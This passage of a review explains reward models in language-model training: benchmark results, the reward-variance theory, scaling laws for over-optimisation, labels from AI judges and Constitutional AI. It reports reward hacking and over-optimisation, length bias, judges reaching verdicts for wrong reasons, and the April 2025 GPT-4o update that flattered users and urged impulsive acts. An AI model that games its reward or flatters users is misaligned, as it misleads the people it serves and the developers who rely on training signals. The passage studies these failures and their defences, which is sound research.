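On the hard comparisons, the best model of 2024 scored below chance overall, and its accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. The newer model is much better, but its accuracy still falls by more than 20 points when the style favours the wrong answer.

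### The best scores in 2026

*Skill-RM* (2026) compares recent reward models on three benchmarks. In its own method, a general language model evaluates answers by following a stored procedure, while the other three models in the table output only a number.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
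| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |

An ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model scores within about two points of the 27-billion-parameter judge on all three tests and easily beats a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It is still weakest on precise instructions, where Malik and colleagues measured 66.3%, against 98.4% for staying on topic. Reasoning before scoring also helps a small model. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) scored 80.3% on RM-Bench when it judged immediately and 88.2% when it reasoned first.

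A reward model's score on a public benchmark can overstate its quality if its developers tuned it to that benchmark. Malik and colleagues compared scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench and found that they agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which suggests that some developers had optimised for the old version. Benchmark prompts can also leak into training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the developers of a popular Skywork model removed 4,957 comparisons from the training data for version 0.2 because these overlapped with RewardBench's prompts.

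Benchmarks for models that handle images work similarly. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer from a vision-language model. The best judges tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the better answer 72% of the time, but developers have since replaced both models several times. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers outputs that mix text and images.

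How a benchmark averages its results can change a reward model's score. *BaseReward* (2025) describes two scores for VL-RewardBench, another image benchmark: the share of all comparisons judged correctly, and the average of the accuracies on each type of task. If a reward model gets 90% of 900 easy comparisons right and 50% of 100 hard ones, the first score is 86% and the second is 70%. Accuracy often differs widely between tasks. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers nine combinations of text, images, video, sound and 3D objects, one specialised reward model scored 74.7% on answers about videos and 51.5% on images made from text.

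### Whether a better score gives a better language model

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well it performs in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used Tülu 3 8B, a fine-tuned open language model, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick the best one. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the test scores of the answers they picked.

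Once a reward model is decent, a higher benchmark score barely predicts better results from reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 language model by PPO with 17 reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks beforehand, and DPO on the same comparisons raised that to 60.3. PPO reached about the same level as DPO with suitable reward models, whose RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped very little. These were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which was fine-tuned separately from the same base model as Tülu 3. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own language model rather than download the finished reward model.

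Evidence from other benchmarks is weaker. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and results after PPO, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The 0.55 figure comes from four reward models and has a p-value of 0.07, so chance could plausibly explain it, although they call the result strong.

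Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain part of the puzzle. Reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward between answers that the language model is likely to write. Suppose three such answers deserve 0, 1 and 2. A reward model that gives them 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 ranks them perfectly, so its accuracy is 100%, but each update barely changes the language model. Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean reward over answers drawn from the language model. They prove that the time training needs to achieve a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

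(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to one eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The result holds whether one measures improvement by the learned reward or the true reward.

To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used scores from ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgement. They fitted five reward models to ArmoRM's choices, varying how many of the comparisons were between Pythia's own answers and how many came from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They also made a compressed copy of the true reward, which ranked answers the same way but with smaller gaps between their scores. All the rewards were on a common overall scale.

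| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, 100% Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Fitted, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Fitted, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

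After one pass over the training prompts, the variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on both kinds of answer combined correlated at −0.40. The negative correlation is largely due to the compressed reward, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in general. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on some of the fitted rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This advantage can disappear with longer training, because the true reward levels off sooner under the fitted rewards and may then fall.

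Reward variance also depends on the language model. A reward model that clearly separates one model's typical answers may give nearly equal rewards to another's. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues' results depended on a shared origin. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking. GRPO may be less affected than other kinds of reinforcement learning because it rescales the rewards within each group.

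### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against the smaller models and tracked the true reward.

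At first both rewards rose. Later the learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward (set to zero at the start) closely followed

d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant a measures how fast quality improves at first, and b measures how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement. For example, best-of-n might have a = 1 and b = 0.1.

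| d | KL divergence, in nats | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

With these constants, the improvement peaks at d = a/(2b) = 5, or 25 nats, and falls back to zero at d = 10. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach the peak, so nobody would ever see the decline. With b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is where log d = a/b − 1. The constants of the two formulas are not comparable. With a = 1, the reinforcement learning peak is at d = 8,100 if b = 0.1, and at about d = 10, or 106 nats, if b = 0.3.

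Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so language models could gain more before quality fell. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A larger language model gained less from the reward because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

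Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same true reward. The two methods looked much more alike when true reward was plotted against learned reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation for every method.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Independent, normally distributed error can't explain the decline. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus such an error, and both have equal variance. Choosing answers with a high learned reward selects partly for high true reward and partly for positive errors, so on average only half of any gain in learned reward is real, but the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed errors, and approximately for small bounded ones. They observed a fall, so either the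 errors have a different distribution or they are not independent of the true reward.

Heavy-tailed errors, which are usually small but occasionally enormous, can make the true reward fall under optimisation. Suppose, for example, that the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly. The remaining answer contains a phrase that earns a huge bonus unrelated to quality, and these bonuses vary so much that the largest one in a batch always decides the winner. Best-of-n then returns the best answer if the batch has no such phrase, and an answer of average quality if it has one.

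| n | Chance that no answer has the phrase | True reward in that case | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | 3.85 | 0.00 |

This reward model's flaw would barely lower its score on an ordinary accuracy test, because only about one pair in 500 contains such an answer, and the model still gets half of those pairs right.

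### Later measurements

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. Win rates rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point, and Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted them well. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the data don't show which formula is right.

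Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of data allows optimisation to go. Their theory treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If training moves the language model by K nats and the reward model has learned from M comparisons, the average gain in true reward is at most

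σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The term with K limits what any reweighting of the reference model can achieve. The term with M reflects how few answers the labels cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the labels give no information about other answers. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, about 600 answers are suitable and the limit is 3.6 standard deviations. A divergence of 6.4 nats is enough to reach this limit, and a larger divergence risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data raises the limit by only 17%.

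Real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. This theory accounts for that only crudely, through p, so the experiments are more important than the proof. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers from a fixed language model and found the highest true reward that best-of-n could reach.

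This peak grew roughly in proportion to the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M without the square root fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows the square root. The researchers got similar results by reweighting the 8,192 answers to imitate an ideal tilted distribution. They did not train a language model toward the reward or use human labels.

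Image quality can decline in the same way, as it did when Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on preference rewards alone.

### Flaws that begin in the labels

A reward model can also be wrong because it accurately reproduces raters' mistakes. Raters who can't easily check an answer may judge it by how thorough or confident it sounds, or by whether it agrees with them. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers probably rewarded copying for much the same reason.

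Steering a language model with a learned reward turns a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the longer answer's reward is higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. At β = 0.1, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e², or about 7.4. If the two answers were equally likely before, the language model now gives the longer one 88% of the time. This happens even though the fitted reward matches the raters' preferences exactly and the optimisation is perfect.

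In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues found that the reward models of 2024 strongly favoured long, heavily formatted answers, and they found signs that language models trained with such reward models pick up this bias. Among four models trained with PPO, those whose reward model did better on hard chat comparisons lost less of their score when the evaluation corrected for length and formatting.

Scoring length separately didn't solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward, a large model from NVIDIA, outputs one score for correctness and another for verbosity. Its correctness scores separated right answers from wrong ones on safety questions, but the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. Limited capacity seems to worsen the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller language models, and models kept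 closer to the reference model during training, relied more on simple features such as length.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a public product involved excessive agreement with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that the company finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

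OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory of past conversations, and added fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the button data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

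The tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the checks required for release did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version anyway, a decision that it later called wrong. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

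The user trial was a poor check on this change. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures, so it partly repeated the signal that training had rewarded. Clicks also record a reaction to one answer, while the harm of constant agreement may appear only over weeks. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

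OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separates the effects of the buttons, memory and the new data. The episode also differs from Gao and colleagues' experiments, which optimised a fixed reward harder, because OpenAI changed the mixture of rewards. Afterwards the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

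### Defences and their measured effects

| Defence | Source | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in reinforcement learning | Gao and colleagues | No gain in true reward at a given divergence |
| Length correction in DPO-type training | *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | Over-optimisation remained and may have worsened |
| Modified training data for the reward model | *Patterning in Practice* | Hard RM-Bench accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6%; easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.0% |
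| More comparisons | Aouad and colleagues | Peak true reward grew roughly with √(log M) |
| Comparisons of the language model's own answers (75% of the data) | Razin and colleagues | Accuracy on those answers rose from 58.7% to 65.6% |

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the true reward depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. This is surprising, since nearly every method includes such a penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping it by hand. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. A penalty can still prevent a decline in the true reward if it halts training near the peak, but the developer has to know where the peak is and can't tell from the learned reward.

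A KL penalty also does little to prevent exploitation of rare, enormous reward errors. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million under the reference model and an undeserved reward of 1,000, while other outputs have rewards near zero. Raising its probability to 1% adds 10 to the average learned reward but only 0.08 nats to the KL divergence. At β = 1, the tilted distribution would consist almost entirely of this output.

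Reward shaping, or transforming the reward before training on it, can remove that incentive. If the developer caps the reward at 4, tilting multiplies the output's odds by e⁴, or about 55, and its probability stays below 0.01%. But a cap also erases differences between very good answers, and according to Razin and colleagues' argument, the smaller variance in reward then slows training. Ban and colleagues' rule for images is more selective, because it cancels a reward only when the image has a known fault.

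An ensemble is a group of separately trained reward models whose scores the developer combines by taking either the average or the lowest. If three reward models give a faulty answer 9, 2 and 1 and a good answer 5, 4 and 5, the lowest scores (1 and 4) expose the fault more clearly than the averages (4 and 4.7). Neither rule helps if all three models overrate answers with the same fault, such as flattery, and reward models trained on the same labels often share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward model errors but do not eliminate it.

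Collecting fresh labels addresses the problem more directly, because it tests the reward model on the language model's current outputs. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017. Mixing new comparisons with old ones may work better than using only new ones. When Razin and colleagues took 75% of the comparisons from the language model's own answers, the reward model's accuracy on those answers was almost as high as with 100%, and its accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers was ten points higher. But their labels came from another reward model, ArmoRM, and they collected them only once, before reinforcement learning began. A language model keeps changing as it trains, so a developer who relies on fresh labels has to keep paying for new ones.

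## Preference labels produced by models

Language models can supply labels for far less money than people can. A judge model is a model that developers prompt or train to compare or rate outputs, and training on its labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLAIF as a default method in the research literature. However, extra labels from one judge don't correct its mistakes. Raters' unrelated mistakes mostly cancel out over many labels, but a judge that overrates some kind of answer tends to do so every time, and the reward function fitted to its labels then overrates those answers too.

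### Asking a model to compare two answers

The judge's prompt contains the user's question, both answers, and an instruction, such as "Reply 1 or 2 for the more helpful answer." Recording the judge's output probabilities preserves more information than recording only its reply. Suppose the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18, with the rest spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.72 by the sum of the two, 0.90, gives the first answer an 80% chance of being preferred.

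When a judge model prefers the first of two answers with 80% probability, some of that preference may come from the answer's position. Suppose the same answer gets only 40% when the order is swapped. In log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), these probabilities are 1.39 and −0.41. If coming first adds a fixed bonus b to an answer's log-odds, the true gap plus b is 1.39 and the true gap minus b is −0.41. The true gap is therefore 0.49, which corresponds to 62%, and b is 0.90. Swapping removes a constant position bonus completely, but it doubles the number of judgements and doesn't fully remove a bonus that depends on which answer comes first. If only the judge's choices were recorded, they would show it picking whichever answer came first. Researchers usually count such a pair as a tie or discard it, which removes many close calls from the data.

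Developers can fit a reward model to these probabilities directly. For a label of 62%, the loss is

−0.62 log σ(Δ) − 0.38 log σ(−Δ),

where Δ is the reward gap, and it is lowest at Δ = 0.49. If the label were simply "the first answer is better", a judge that always gives the same reply would push the gap up without limit, as 100 unanimous raters would. The probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that the judge is right about 62% of the time when it gives 62%.

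The judge can also replace the reward model. It rates each new answer during reinforcement learning, and its rating serves as the reward. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found that this worked better than first fitting a reward model to the judge's labels. However, a large judge then has to run on every answer in training.

Vision-language models can judge images in the same way. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) had a small vision-language model compare images of simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer. They told the model the goal and asked what the images have in common, how they differ with respect to the goal, and which one is better. A network fitted to these labels then estimates how close each image is to the goal. The labels are noisy, but the estimates only supplement a real reward for finishing the task,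 with each step also rewarded for the change in the estimate. Over a whole attempt, these extra rewards add up to a constant set by the starting position, so wrong labels can slow learning but don't change which behaviour is best. When an image generator is trained toward a judge's labels, wrong labels can change which images are rewarded most, because the learned reward is usually the whole objective.

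### Constitutional AI and its successors

A judge's labels depend on the instructions in its prompt. The two-stage method in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) gave the judge written principles and used no human labels for harmlessness.

The first stage produces examples for supervised fine-tuning. An already helpful model answers a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house. The program then gives the model its own answer and one of the principles, and prompts it to criticise and rewrite the answer. After several rounds with different principles, the developers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.

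In the second stage, a judge model replaces the human raters for harmlessness. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and the judge chooses between them in a multiple-choice question that includes a principle, such as "choose the less harmful answer." The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the preference labels. The developers fit a reward model to these labels and to human labels for helpfulness, then use it to train the language model by reinforcement learning.

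Crowdworkers rated the resulting models at least as highly as models trained on human labels for harmlessness. The judge's labels improved when it reasoned step by step first. Reward models trained on human comparisons still performed somewhat better than judges of up to 52 billion parameters, but the paper predicted that larger judges would catch up. People also chose the principles and labelled helpfulness.

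By 2026 much of the research had moved from general principles to rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. If a user wants an advertisement of under 100 characters that names the product, a rubric can include the length limit and the product name as criteria, while a principle such as "choose the more helpful answer" gives a judge little to check. Some methods generate the rubric once per prompt, while others generate it after comparing the two answers.

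### Training a judge to reason before deciding

Developers can also train the judge, though this reintroduces some human labels. A generative reward model writes an analysis before it gives a verdict or a rating. Training often starts with supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's analyses, filtered to those whose verdict matches the recorded label. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the judge writes several analyses of the same pair, and each receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

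Suppose a judge trained with GRPO analyzes a pair eight times and reaches the right verdict six times. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right analysis has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight were right, every advantage would be zero and the judge would learn nothing from the pair. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore kept only pairs that their judge got right in two to six of eight attempts in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*.

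Their judge, STEP-GRM, writes a rubric for the pair, decides which answer wins on each criterion (or calls a tie), and then gives an overall verdict. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a first step in which the judge lists the differences between the answers, marks each as material or immaterial, and turns only the material ones into criteria. To prepare examples for fine-tuning, they hid the answers from the stronger model while it wrote the rubric, so that it had to work from the list of differences and couldn't invent criteria to suit the answer it preferred.

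Using a judge that compares pairs as a reward takes a lot of computation. Ranking 16 answers by comparing every pair takes 120 judgements, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders, whereas rating each answer alone takes 16. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, describe schemes that need fewer judgements, such as a knockout tournament or comparing every answer with one reference answer, but note that nobody has clearly measured how much accuracy these schemes lose.

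One method trains a judge to rate single answers, using labels that only mark which of two answers is better. The judge writes several critiques of each answer, and each critique ends in a rating. One version of the method compares each critique's rating with all the ratings of the other answer. The critique's reward is the fraction of these comparisons in which the preferred answer has the higher rating.

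| Answer | Ratings from three critiques | Rewards for the critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 8, 7, 5 | 1, 1, 0.67 |
| Rejected | 6, 4, 4 | 0.67, 1, 1 |

The critique that rated the good answer 5 and the critique that rated the bad answer 6 receive the lowest rewards, so training makes them less probable. Song and colleagues trained their judge on about 21,000 human comparisons. Across three benchmarks, it did an average of 2.8% better than earlier generative models that rate single answers, and it came close to the best judges that compare pairs.

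### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A model that judges which of two responses is better can pick the right one without a good reason, because there are only two choices. If its reasoning is sound on half of all pairs and it picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is 75%, and a third of its correct verdicts are luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that model judges often paired a correct verdict with a flawed critique. It also found that models almost never reached a correct answer by invalid reasoning in mathematics, where a wrong method rarely leads to the right number.

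*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of correct verdicts that rest on the wrong reasons. For each pair of responses, Gemini 3 Pro wrote reference reasons, then checked whether a judge's analysis identified the same deciding factors. The results below are for comparisons from HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of these with the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B (trained as a judge) | 74.7% | 59.0% |
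| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |

These judges are similarly accurate, but the quality of their reasons varies widely. Lai and colleagues conclude that reasoning before the verdict reduces the problem of poor reasons. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model fit that pattern, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with reasoning on all three benchmarks they used. The method may also count some sound judgements as wrong, because there can be more than one good reason for the same verdict on a pair.

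In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split human experts' written explanations into separate points. They then had 19 language models list five reasons for each verdict and counted how many of the experts' points each model found. Even the best models found only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were similarly accurate, but o3-mini found only slightly more than half as many points as o3. For example, both chose the right answer to a request for advertisements of up to 100 characters, and o3 checked the lengths and identified that the losing answer never named the product. The reasons from o3-mini included the winner's emoji and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but none of the experts' four points.

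Training on verdicts alone can make this worse. The next table shows what happened to judges' reasons in four sets of experiments. The last column covers judges that were also rewarded for their reasons or for their verdicts on individual criteria.

| Source | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on verdicts alone | Trained on reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues (Qwen3-14B) | Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
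| *RIGHTDIFF* | Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Experts' points found | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* | Correct verdicts on single criteria | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |

In the three cases with matching accuracy figures, training on verdicts alone raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points while the reasons got worse. But Lai and colleagues' smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, gave slightly fewer wrong reasons on HelpSteer3 after the same training. *RIGHTDIFF* and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* share a first author and much of their training data, so they aren't independent evidence.

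The remedies check the judge's reasons against another model or reference evidence. Lai and colleagues reward the judge only if its verdict is right and a second model accepts its reasons. STEP-GRM gives a separate 4-billion-parameter model the two answers and a single criterion, but not the judge's overall verdict. The judge earns reward for each criterion on which the two models agree, so it can't earn more simply by choosing its preferred answer on every criterion. *RIGHTDIFF* compares the differences the judge lists with reference evidence and limits how many count. Without that limit, the average number of differences rose from 3.3 to 8.1 per pair, because a longer list has more chances of a match. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but their judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

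There is some evidence that training with judges that give better reasons produces better language models. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with each of two judges that had nearly equal accuracy. The reward rose in both runs, but the model's average score on other tests rose only with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B. Across all their judges, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the trained model's results. The share of pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons were right had a correlation of 0.95 with those results. These figures come from a handful of judges, half of them Qwen models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the exact values could easily change.

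### Tests of human against automated labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran the classic test of model-produced labels in *RLAIF*, another version of *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on either human labels or a judge model's labels, then had people compare the results. For summaries and helpful dialogue, people strongly preferred both kinds of model to one with only supervised fine-tuning, by margins that were not statistically different. They also liked the two equally when comparing them directly. For harmless dialogue, the model trained on the judge's labels did better.

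Later results are less consistent. *RLTHF* (2025) used DPO to train models on the same comparisons, with labels from different sources. The table gives the models' win rates.

| Dataset | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | GPT-4o mini's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless dialogue) | 55.7% | 49.2% | (not tested) |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 60.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |

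GPT-4o's labels worked nearly as well as human labels on summaries but fell 6.5 points behind on dialogue. One possible reason is that HH-RLHF mixes labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a judge with a single prompt can't reproduce both. On summaries, the smaller model's labels lowered the win rate by another 2.8 points, so the choice of judge also matters.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared more recent judges by using each to label data for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table adds the result from *RIGHTDIFF*, which used the same language model and benchmarks. RLCF labels answers with a checklist for each prompt, RubricRM is a trained judge that writes rubrics, and Skywork-RM is an ordinary reward model that outputs a number. All of these win rates are based on language models' judgments of the answers.

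| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Prompted judge | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| RLCF | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| RubricRM | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| Skywork-RM | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| STEP-GRM (8 billion parameters) | 56.6 | 47.7 | 42.1 |
| RIGHTDIFF (8 billion parameters) | 56.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 |

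Training on the prompted judge's labels made the model worse on AlpacaEval, while checklists helped a little and the trained judges helped more. But Skywork-RM, which produces no reasons, scored within about a point of the best judge after the length correction. The sources differ in size, training data and method, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of rubrics. It also doesn't compare human labels with automated ones, because the trained judges learned partly from human comparisons.

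The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that early results were so favourable to automated labels partly because researchers tested mostly on chat. It reports that broader tests give a more mixed picture and argues that automated labels will never fully replace human ones. Results also depend on who rates the final models. Lee and colleagues used human raters, whereas a test that uses models both to label the training data and to judge the outcome can't detect a preference that those models share.

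### Length and self-preference

Length is one such preference, and the table above gives a measure of it. With STEP-GRM's labels, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 14.2 points, but by only 5.9 after correction for length. The correction also removed more than half of the gain for RubricRM, Skywork-RM and RIGHTDIFF. Both papers present their corrected scores, which are the highest in the table, as evidence that their judges resist length bias, but much of each raw gain was still associated with longer answers.

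The correction applies only to evaluation. During training, developers can instead make the judge give evidence for its choices. Wang, Liu and colleagues tracked several kinds of shallow reason, including praise for one answer with no comparison to the other. This kind made up 17.8% of their judge's reasons before reinforcement learning and 62.0% after training on verdicts alone. When they also rewarded the reasons, it fell to 0.05%. Reasons that cited only format, length or tone also rose sharply after training on verdicts alone, but returned close to their original level when the reasons were rewarded.

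Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote or that resembles its own. It is hard to measure because a strong judge may also write better answers, so its high ratings of them may be partly deserved. For example, in Lai and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro gave the wrong reasons for only 5.6% of its correct verdicts, less than half the rate of the next-best judge, but it had also written the reference reasons and checked the judges' reasons against them.

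Developers can reduce the risk of self-preference by using human references and an independent judge. When Wang, Liu and colleagues compared models' reasons with those of human experts, Gemini 3 Pro was again among the strongest, so its good result isn't entirely self-preference. They also replaced Qwen3 Plus, the model that did the matching, with DeepSeek-R1. The two gave almost identical scores (R² = 0.983), probably because deciding whether two reasons mean the same thing depends less on taste than deciding which answer is better.

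### A model that judges its own answers

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, the same model writes several answers to each prompt and then rates them. A program pairs a highly rated answer with a poorly rated one, and the model trains on these pairs, for example by DPO. The updated model writes and rates the answers for the next round.

A model can learn from its own ratings because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* found that RLAIF worked even when the judge was the initial version of the model being trained. More recently, Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using the verdicts of a fixed copy of itself.

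| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2 (chat) | 26.5 | 46.6 |
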